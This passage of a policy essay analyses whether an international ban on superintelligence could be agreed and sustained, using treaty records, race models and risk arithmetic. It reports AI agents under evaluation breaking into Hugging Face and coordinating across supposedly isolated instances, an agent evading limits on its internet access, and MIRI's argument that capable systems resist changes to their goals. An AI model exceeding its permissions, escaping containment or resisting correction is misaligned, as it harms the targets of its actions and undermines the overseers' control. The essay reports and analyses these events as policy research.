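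Models can also improve after training. Someone can write better prompts, connect several copies of a model, or let it reason for longer before it answers. The draft's definition of AI development methods excludes techniques that leave a model's weights unchanged, so much of this would remain legal. Restrictions that target only training, such as slow connections between chips, would not prevent it. The technical body would test models for such gains, but if it found a dangerous gain, governments would have to restrict the use of models that people had already downloaded.

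### Hidden state projects

A government that wanted to cheat on a ban would need chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million frontier AI chips that Epoch could not link to a specific company, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

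These chips would not all need to be in one place, although training works best when they are. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no unusual cooling equipment outside. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not fully rule out concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger sites would be difficult to hide. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors would struggle to find data centres underwater, or otherwise hidden and well guarded.

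Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how long such a site could stay secret, but it would need to do so until its training run finished. On the 16-bit assumptions used for the sixteen-chip cluster, 100,000 H100s would take 7.6 months to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, and 10,000 would take more than six years. After two years of progress at 3x a year, the larger site could get the same result in 26 days and the smaller one in eight and a half months. A dangerous secret project would therefore probably have to be very large early in a ban, but a smaller one might be enough a few years later.

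Hidden chips also wear out. If half of them fail every three years and nobody can replace them, the stockpile becomes less dangerous only if algorithmic progress stays below about 1.26x a year (the cube root of 2). Every estimate in the table is far higher than that, so waiting for hidden chips to break would work only if the research restrictions were very effective.

### Open defection

A government might withdraw from a ban, as North Korea did from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme. The MIRI draft's threat of military action might deter a small country, but it is much less credible against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each superpower permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

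*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how a pause between two leading powers could break down. One country starts six months behind the other. It would need twelve months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level, because it had progressed mostly by copying and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Both countries' computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so after two years the same secret work would take only 5.7 months. The leader would have less time to react and would have to spend more on monitoring, until monitoring cost more than the agreement was worth.

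In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement lasts 25.5 months if both sides also carry out verified safety research. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. They assume that computing power keeps growing, whereas the MIRI draft would let the two governments limit chip production. Gan's model is therefore a strong argument for including such a limit, and a reason to doubt that a pause would last if companies remained free to build data centres.

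### Decades or for ever

An annual hazard combines all these dangers into the chance that the ban fails in a given year if it has not failed before. With a constant hazard h, the chance that the ban lasts n years is (1 − h)^n.

| Annual hazard | Even odds of failure within | Chance of lasting 20 years | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 36% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
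| 2% | 35 years | 67% | 13% | 2 in a billion |
| 1% | 69 years | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.07% | 990 years | 99% | 93% | 50% |

A ban with a 2% chance of failing each year would have about a two-thirds chance of lasting 20 years and even odds of lasting 35, but almost no chance of lasting 1,000. Someone who wants superintelligence never to exist would need a ban with about one-thirtieth of that annual risk just to have even odds of reaching 1,000 years.

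Past treaties suggest which of these hazards is realistic. Five of the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite had no fixed end date, or could have continued beyond their initial term:

| Treaty | In force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Ended after Japan gave notice |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew, citing Russian violations |
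| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | Still in force, but North Korea left |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | Still in force, but the Soviet Union violated it |

Together the five treaties were in force for about 181 years, and three of them collapsed, a hazard of 1.7% a year. At that rate, a treaty has even odds of collapsing within about 41 years. Adding three precedents that still stand (the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention) lowers the hazard to 0.9%, with even odds at about 76 years. Eight treaties are a small sample, and the result depends on which ones are included. With any selection, the record is too short to support a claim of 0.07%, because establishing a hazard that low with 95% confidence would take more than 4,000 treaty-years without a collapse.

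Counting collapses also makes treaties look more successful than they are, because a prohibition can fail while it remains in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested their first nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, India after only four years. The treaty probably kept down the number of nuclear powers, but Scher and colleagues stress that a ban on superintelligence must not allow even one such failure.

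The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent. The Soviet Union helped found the convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme at about the same time, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, but the government blamed contaminated meat, and outside experts disagreed for years about the cause. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992, seventeen years after the convention took effect.

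Violations of the MIRI draft treaty should be easier to detect than violations of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. Large data centres are also easier to recognise than laboratories, which can make vaccines and weapons with similar equipment. But the Soviet bioweapons programme employed several times more people than the top AI companies have researchers (about 5,000), and foreign governments still took well over a decade to confirm that it existed. This should lower confidence in any plan that relies on staff to reveal a secret project.

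A ban could last much longer than these averages suggest if its hazard fell over time. If the hazard started at 2% a year and halved every twenty years, as people lost the relevant skills and governments grew used to the rules, the ban would have a 56% chance of never failing. If the hazard instead doubled every twenty years because training kept getting cheaper, the ban would have even odds of failing within 23 years. For a permanent ban, whether the hazard rises or falls therefore matters more than its starting level. Which way it moves depends heavily on whether governments can stop algorithmic progress.

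## What would bring states to agree

A ban can last only if governments agree to it. Whether the United States and China would agree depends on what their leaders think would happen to the winner of a race to superintelligence. The usual objection, that they never would because each gains by racing whatever the other does, holds only if those leaders expect the winner to benefit.

### When racing pays

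Suppose countries A and B each choose between racing for superintelligence and stopping. If both stop, nothing changes and each scores 0. If only one races, it gains a dominant position and scores 10, while its rival scores -10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the gains and losses cancel out on average, but racing lowers each country's score by 2. For now, the scores leave out any danger from the AI itself. The table gives A's score first.

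| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| A races | 10, −10 | −2, −2 |

If state B stops, state A scores 10 by racing and 0 by stopping. If B races, A scores −2 by racing and −10 by stopping. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and score −2, although both would have scored 0 if they had both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

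The RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) analyses a similar game, in which two countries choose between a normal programme and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks, the countries tend to accelerate. When the perceived risks are larger, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, so it cannot show whether the two would agree not to build it.

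Now suppose that a superintelligence has a probability p of killing everyone, including its builders, and that both governments score this outcome as −100. A country that races alone then has an expected score of 10(1 − p) − 100p. The next table gives A's score for different values of p.

| What the countries do | No danger | 5% chance that everyone dies | 20% chance | Certain death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
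| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A races alone | 10 | 4.5 | −12 | −100 |
| B races alone | −10 | −14.5 | −28 | −100 |
| Both race | −2 | −6.9 | −21.6 | −100 |

At 5%, A does best by racing, whatever B does. Above about 9%, A does better by stopping if B stops, but should still race if B races. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are then both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do. If death is certain, racing cannot help anyone. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the case with two stable outcomes a trust dilemma, and argues that the usual reasons for racing also make a race extremely dangerous.

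The trust required falls quickly as the danger grows. If the chance of death is 10%, A should stop only if it is at least 88% confident that B will stop too. The required confidence falls to 35% when the chance of death is 20%, and to 8% when it is 50%. Inspections therefore matter most when leaders think the danger is real but modest.

These results depend on how bad leaders consider extinction compared with losing. The 9% threshold rises to 33% if they consider extinction only twice as bad, and to 50% if they consider the two equally bad.

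*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, relies on the last column of the table. It argues that no government that understood the threat would want to race, since its own leaders would die. It concedes that a reckless state might gamble on a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but says the real odds are much worse. On the scores used here, leaders would not have to believe that death is certain, or even likely, to agree to a ban, but both governments would have to be convinced of the danger. If A puts the danger at 20% and B puts it at 2%, B expects to gain 7.8 by racing alone, so it will race, and A's best reply is to race as well.

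Such a disagreement is quite possible. Amadori and colleagues distinguish the "extinction doctrine", that humanity will lose control of superintelligence, from the "dominance doctrine", that the first country to build it will control it and gain overwhelming military superiority. They note that people in both camps expect rapid progress and agree that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be unstoppable. The camps disagree about whether someone will find a way to control it in time. A government that expects someone to succeed is in one of the table's first two columns.

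Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out a more detailed version of the game. In their model a country that races is more likely to win but accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it does. A country's expected payoff is

P(it wins) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(it loses) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here s is the chance that the country's own superintelligence would be safe, and r is the same for its rival's (1 after a pause, 0.85 after a race). W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and C is the cost of losing control, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win. For two evenly matched countries, their formulas give the following thresholds:

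| Assumptions | C at which a country pauses if its rival pauses | C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technical uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the countries face a trust dilemma. Uncertainty about how to build superintelligence lowers both thresholds, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race. Agreement is harder when the countries are unequal. If one country would win the race 73% of the time when both behave alike, the first row's lower threshold drops to 0.4 for the leader but rises to 2.8 for the follower. American companies are ahead, so China may need more persuading than the United States.

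The model is limited evidence about a ban, partly because its 15% risk is an assumption based loosely on expert surveys. It also describes a successful delay, since one country still wins safely after both pause. A permanent ban would offer less because neither country would ever collect the prize. The preprint's co-authors include Aguirre and another member of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition.

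### What a race does to safety

Even developers who fear a disaster may take too few precautions when they compete. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between n teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precautions wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does. Enmity, e, runs from 0, for teams that don't mind losing, to 1, for teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

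Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that reduces its precautions by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss are equal when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

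Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for better-informed teams. Some of the resulting chances of disaster are:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

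Less hostility between teams makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. Surprisingly, information about the teams' progress makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Without that information, a team can't tell when cutting corners would help it win.

This result, which seems to count against a treaty that depends on inspections, comes from a race in which teams choose once and cannot respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Danger begins when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate. When the firms are level, both do better by slowing to the pace of safety if the annual risk from racing exceeds the profit growth they give up. For example, if profits would grow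 by 20% a year at full speed and safety advances half as fast as the firms could, slowing down lowers that growth by 10 percentage points, so it is worthwhile once the risk is above about 10% a year.

As in the trust dilemma, a common interest in slowing down is not always enough. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, restraint is the only one when it is high, and in between the firms could settle into either. In this model secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides its best systems can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Their finding about secrecy is the more relevant one for a treaty, because inspections are meant to let each side respond when the other cheats.

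### Three obstacles and three routes

Cappelen and colleagues name three obstacles to a ban. The world does not agree that AI threatens humanity's existence. Governments and companies want the benefits, and will find AI harder to give up as it spreads through the economy and people's private lives. Even if every developer agreed that the danger was too great, each would bear only part of the risk it created while keeping most of the reward.

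Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the lack of agreement with a 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared AI with the emergencies that led states to direct industry during the world wars and said, "We don't have clear and present danger."

They describe three ways humanity might overcome these obstacles. One is reflection, in which governments conclude after a long public debate that the technology is too dangerous. The decision could be moral, as with the abolition of slavery, or selfish, if powerful people realised that superintelligence would threaten their position. A selfish decision is easier to imagine happening quickly, though it would appeal less to leaders who expected to control the superintelligence themselves.

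AI systems might also persuade people to stop. Cappelen and colleagues cite an argument that advanced systems would not want to improve themselves, perhaps because a more capable successor might not share their goals. Current systems may already be persuasive enough. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. But AI systems might not use this skill to argue for a ban, and their developers could train them not to.

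The remaining route is an accident that frightens governments into acting. It could provide the missing evidence of danger. It could also help states coordinate, because it would draw everyone's attention to the same capability at the same time and so give them an obvious thing to ban.

### Whether accidents would help

Most accidents would not lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues think that an accident would have to be large, clearly the work of an AI system, and hard to prevent with a simple fix. Otherwise people would blame a careless operator or correct the fault and carry on. Larger accidents are more likely to lead to a ban but less likely to happen. Suppose, for illustration, that a minor accident has an 80% chance of happening and a 2% chance of causing a ban if it does, while one that kills thousands has a 10% chance of happening and a 30% chance of causing a ban. The larger accident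 is then the more likely route to a ban (3% against 1.6%). A near-miss might also be enough, as might a faked accident if nobody exposed it.

Harm from a technology has only sometimes held it back. The Hindenburg fire ended passenger travel by airship, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 injured nobody but did lasting damage to nuclear power in the United States. But American utilities had begun cancelling reactors before the accident, and two new ones started up at an existing plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. Air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, yet no government has banned cars. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that none of their examples has held back a technology for close to a thousand years.

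Their most contested claim is that preventing accidents may prevent a ban. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. Safety technology stops it, so nobody feels the need to halt development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that much safety research has a hidden downside, and propose "accident leveraging", working to turn any accident that happens into support for a ban. This gives them some reason to favor holding companies liable after an accident over licensing models beforehand. They do not say that people should let every accident happen, since a given accident might hardly affect the chance of a ban.

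An accident that killed 100,000 people would, on average, save more lives than it took if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 80,000. But the same reasoning could justify causing a massacre, and it holds only if the accident makes the world safer. The accident might instead lead governments to take over AI projects, blame a rival and race in secret. If that is as likely as a ban, the accident would not lower the overall chance of extinction.

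In the story of the small city, the later disaster happened because people ignored an attack that had nearly succeeded, not because of the safety technology. If near-misses can persuade governments, developers could prevent accidents and publish what almost happened, which would provide much of the warning that a disaster would, without the deaths.

### What happened in 2026

An incident in July 2026 partly tested these ideas. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. AI systems were clearly responsible, but the damage was small compared with the accidents Cappelen and colleagues have in mind, and the cause seemed fixable with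 stronger barriers around the agents.

The response was about what their account would predict. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose own models had breached three organisations, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after an OpenAI agent evaded limits on its internet access during training, the company announced a broader pause covering its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

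These pauses show that a company will sometimes stop before its rivals do. They are weaker evidence about whether it would stay stopped, because a company with a lead of months loses little of it by pausing for a few weeks. The companies also set the terms themselves and could resume whenever they liked.

The political response went further than the accident alone might have suggested. On 12 September, Amodei, who two years earlier had said there was no clear and present danger, argued for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several other American AI companies soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, urging the American government to back an international effort to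 develop the tools for slowing AI. Neither proposal included a permanent ban, and critics warned that government intervention could protect the leading companies from competition.

President Trump refused to slow AI down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his September declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That is close to the winner-takes-all assumption under which racing is hardest to stop. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord might make companies more careful, but it does not limit what they may build, and no Chinese company signed it.

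The talks with China bear more directly on the trust dilemma. Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that on 25 September the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and that another exchange is due by November. Neither government promised to stop anything, but the channel could give both sides the same evidence of danger, and regular talks could make each less certain that the other will race.

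That certainty may be mistaken. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. Critics of a moratorium point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. An American president would find it hard to rely on the difference between a company's plan and a government's policy. In a trust dilemma, a state can start a race because it wrongly believes the other side is already racing.

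American opinion is more cautious than American policy. Roussel and colleagues report a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll as support, but it dates from 2023 and found that 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity, which is a different question. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, cites two newer polls, whose results an AI agent collected for its author. In a Pew poll of February 2026, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In a YouGov poll of October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity someday.

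This is support for a delay, since the 64% agreed to wait for safety rather than give up superintelligence forever. It may not be enough to change policy, because people can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still vote on other issues. These polls also cover only one of the two countries that matter most.

Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who have called for binding limits on superintelligence. American supporters of a prohibition range from Susan Rice, a national security adviser under Barack Obama, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Even Miotti, who campaigns for a treaty, calls it "a tall order" and sees little appetite in Washington for international cooperation. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful".

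Cappelen and colleagues set three conditions for a ban: leaders must believe that AI is extremely dangerous, conclude that the danger outweighs the benefits, and manage to coordinate. As a rough forecast, if each condition has an even chance of being met once the earlier ones are, the chance of a ban is 12.5%, not counting the risk that inspection or enforcement later fails. Raising the first chance to 90% because of the events of 2026 would bring the total to only 22.5%. If the fast forecasts of superintelligence are right, leaders have only a year or two to meet all three conditions, which makes a ban even less likely.

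### Ozone, chemical weapons and human cloning

Governments have agreed to give up other technologies, most successfully in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Chemists had warned of the danger in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported severe thinning over Antarctica. Governments signed before researchers had firmly established the cause of that thinning, so a treaty does not always require complete scientific agreement. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer countries comply. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

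But the incentives were unusually favourable. American officials estimated that the United States would gain from cutting these chemicals even if it acted alone, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Manufacturers could also sell substitutes, whereas superintelligence has no obvious substitute for someone who wants military dominance. The ozone layer can also recover despite some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical, and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell and the ozone layer kept recovering, but a ban on superintelligence might fail after one comparable violation.

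Agreement on chemical weapons took much longer. After the gas attacks of the First World War, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use but not their possession. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans both, came in 1993. By then the weapons had limited value against troops with protective equipment, and the superpowers had nuclear weapons to deter each other. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks. The convention now has 193 members, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining it in 2013. Most governments had seen chemical weapons in action and no longer much needed them, but a ban on superintelligence would require them to give up something that nobody has seen and that might be worth more than any existing weapon.

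Human cloning is the closest parallel in one respect, because governments acted before anyone had done it. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of babies, and European states opened a binding protocol for signature within a year. A worldwide treaty failed because governments, though nearly all opposed to cloned babies, could not agree on whether to allow cloned embryos for medical research. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. A treaty on superintelligence could fail in the same way, with governments agreeing about the final product but not about which research leads to it. There would also be a stronger incentive to break it, because AI would bring a country money and military power. Cloning babies would bring little money and no military power, which is largely why that taboo has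 held.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists doubt that rivals will ever trust each other enough for a treaty, and propose relying on threats instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps first by secretly corrupting its training runs and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter any state from trying.

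The main advantage of deterrence is that it can work on leaders who see no danger in the AI itself. In the first payoff table, a country gains 10 by racing alone. If sabotage would instead leave it with a loss of 5, the expected gain from racing turns negative once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds two-thirds (10 × 1/3 − 5 × 2/3 = 0). Rivals also have reason to act because they would be in danger whether the country lost control of its superintelligence or kept it.

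Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the superpowers are already in this situation. To keep it stable, they say, governments would have to tell one another what would trigger each kind of attack, build data centres far from cities, and make them transparent to outsiders. These measures require much of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to replace.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threats would be credible. Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a well-protected project, and it is hard to imagine either of the two leading countries, both nuclear-armed, bombing the other over research that looks harmless. Either country might take that risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, but by then it could be too late. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum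 add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if developers made their projects resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could stop them only with missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

Deterrence also needs a clear line, and AI progress offers few. A training run for a better chatbot can look much like one for a superintelligence, and a company that uses AI to speed up its own research may cross the line without building anything new. A treaty would at least define a violation in advance. The MIRI draft combines the two approaches by permitting sabotage against projects that break its published limits. Without agreed limits, the country attacked might take the sabotage as the start of a war.

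## What alignment would have to achieve before a delay could end

Most members of the public who support a halt want it to be temporary, so a treaty would need a rule for ending it. The best-known rule is in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. Governments could keep the prohibition even after the statement's two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, were met.

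Scher and colleagues suggest a longer list of conditions for their draft treaty, though they leave the details open.

| Condition | Statement | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Research record | Not mentioned | Years of successfully solving alignment-related problems |
| Expert agreement | Broad consensus that development will be safe and controllable | Established consensus that the alignment methods work |
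| Public support | Strong | Not mentioned |
| Who may build it | Not mentioned | A cautious project under worldwide monitoring |
| Misuse and spread | Not mentioned | Strong controls |
| Other problems | Not mentioned | Leaders may also require progress on unemployment, concentrated power and international instability |

Scientists could agree that a method works and still expect a hurried company to apply it badly. That would satisfy MIRI's condition for expert agreement, which concerns methods, but not the Statement's. MIRI proposes the monitored project to address that problem.

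Neither list includes a test of whether the scientists are right. During a halt, researchers would have to build their track record on models much weaker than a superintelligence. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, even a well-funded crash programme would probably fail to identify a working solution, because few people can judge the proposals and many have strong incentives to oversell their own. The programme's leaders would have to be willing to reject every proposal they received.

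### What robust alignment has to withstand

Alignment is robust if it holds when conditions change. For a superintelligence, the changes that matter most are new situations, greater capability, many copies, successor systems and deliberate tampering.

Training rewards a system for its behaviour, and the goals it acquires may only partly match those its developers intended. MIRI compares this with human evolution. A taste for sweet and fatty food once helped people eat well, but it became harmful after they invented junk food. The most important new situation for a superintelligence would be its first real chance to take power. MIRI likens testing it beforehand to using a board game to find out whether candidates would abuse high office, when they know they are being watched.

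Greater capability can make a tolerable goal dangerous, because the system can pursue it much further. Greater capability also weakens supervision. Developers train today's models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and this method stops working when the raters cannot understand a plan or foresee its consequences.

Running more copies of a model creates more chances for something to go wrong. If each of a million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of turning against people in a given year, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. But copies of one model share the same weights and flaws. This would make the chance of any failure lower than 63%, but many copies might fail together, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

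One misaligned system might not be fatal if aligned ones could stop it. Leonard Dung raised this possibility, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne offer a simple model of it in *Responses to Critics* (2025). Suppose any superintelligence has a 90% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 90% chance of survival. If there are many, about 90% of them will be aligned, and if they bargain peacefully, humanity will survive with about 90% of the resources.

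Cappelen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the apparent safety advantage of the world with many systems. The systems might fight instead of bargaining, the misaligned ones might be able to destroy humanity anyway, and the aligned ones might be less capable. The model also assumes that each system turns out aligned or misaligned independently of the others, which would not be true of copies of one AI system.

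Aligned systems would probably help design their successors, so alignment would have to carry over from each generation to the next. If each transition had a 99% chance of preserving it, the chance of preserving it through fifty transitions would be about 60% (0.99^50). MIRI expects a capable system to resist changes to its goals, because a system with new goals would no longer pursue the old ones. This resistance could protect a good goal, but it would also make a bad one harder to correct.

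Alignment research can do least about tampering. Users already find inputs that make models break their developers' rules, and better training might make models resist them. But training cannot stop someone who steals a model's weights from retraining it to pursue different goals. Robustness therefore depends partly on security and law, so the controls on misuse and spread in MIRI's list are essential.

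### How small risks add up

Even very robust alignment might occasionally fail. If the chance of a disastrous failure is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Annual risk | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

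Keeping the total below 1% for 1,000 years would thus require an annual risk of about 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such a standard. They argue that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human operator, a regulator's rule or a shutdown switch, and that near-perfect safety requires very precise control, whereas crude actions can do great harm. They direct this argument mainly at oversight, in which people detect and disable dangerous systems, but think it also creates problems for alignment. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) contains an earlier version of the argument.

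Cappelen and colleagues expect dangers and safeguards to advance unevenly, even though AI could help make AI safer. At times a new ability would have no adequate safeguard, and over thousands of years the risk from these periods would accumulate. Developers would also be unlikely to stop once they had a safe system, because they might gain a lot of power by giving up a little control.

The total is much smaller if the annual risk falls over time. Suppose that it starts at 0.1% and halves every ten years, so that each year's risk is 0.933 times the previous year's. The sum is then

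0.1% × (1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + …) = 0.1% ÷ (1 − 0.933) ≈ 1.5%

This is the total for all future time. Cappelen and colleagues expect progress to be uneven, so suppose also that new generations of AI regularly push the risk back up to 0.1%.

| How the annual risk changes | Total over 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 63% |
| Halves every ten years | 1.5% |
| Halves every hundred years | 13% |
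| Halves every ten years, but a new generation resets it every hundred years | 14% |
| Halves every ten years, but a new generation resets it every ten years | 53% |

The argument is therefore strongest if AI never stops acquiring dangerous new abilities. A civilisation could gradually learn to manage AI that stayed at one level of capability, but it would lose most of the benefit of that experience if it introduced a new generation of AI every decade.

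### Whether failures are independent

Cappelen and colleagues claim only that small risks tend to accumulate if they are "not perfectly correlated", which doesn't require failures to be fully independent. The claim is true, but the total risk depends greatly on how strong the correlation is. All four cases in the next table have a 0.1% risk in the first year.

| Where the risk comes from | Total over 1,000 years |
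|---|---|
| A fresh 0.1% chance of disaster every year | 63% |
| A 10% chance that the method has a flaw, which would cause disaster with a chance of 1% a year | 10% |
| A 1% chance that the method has a flaw, which would cause disaster with a chance of 10% a year | 1% |
| A 0.1% chance that the method fails in the first year, and no danger afterwards | 0.1% |

When the danger comes from a possible flaw, each safe year is evidence that the flaw does not exist. In the second case, a century without disaster would lower the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 4%, and the annual risk would fall with it. So correlation between years is one reason to expect the risk to fall.

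A real civilisation would probably face both sorts of danger. Its alignment theory might contain a mistake that affects every system, and new models, operators and attackers would also keep appearing. Cappelen and colleagues are most convincing about the dangers that keep arising, because the total risk from a mistaken theory can't exceed the chance that the theory is wrong.

Correlation between safeguards has the opposite effect. Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail only one time in 1,000 if they were independent, but one time in ten if the same trick defeated them all. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another should put the chance of destruction higher than it first appears, because of how the layers of protection relate to one another. Grossi also separates risk from uncertainty, which is roughly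 the difference between knowing the odds and not knowing them. Nobody has measured the annual chance that superintelligence will fail, so the figures here can show what a standard requires but not whether anyone has met it.

### Whether the first attempt must succeed

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people must align the first superintelligence correctly because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Engineers usually improve a design by testing it and learning from its failures. MIRI accepts that this works for today's models, but argues that many of the problems of superintelligence will not appear in weaker systems.

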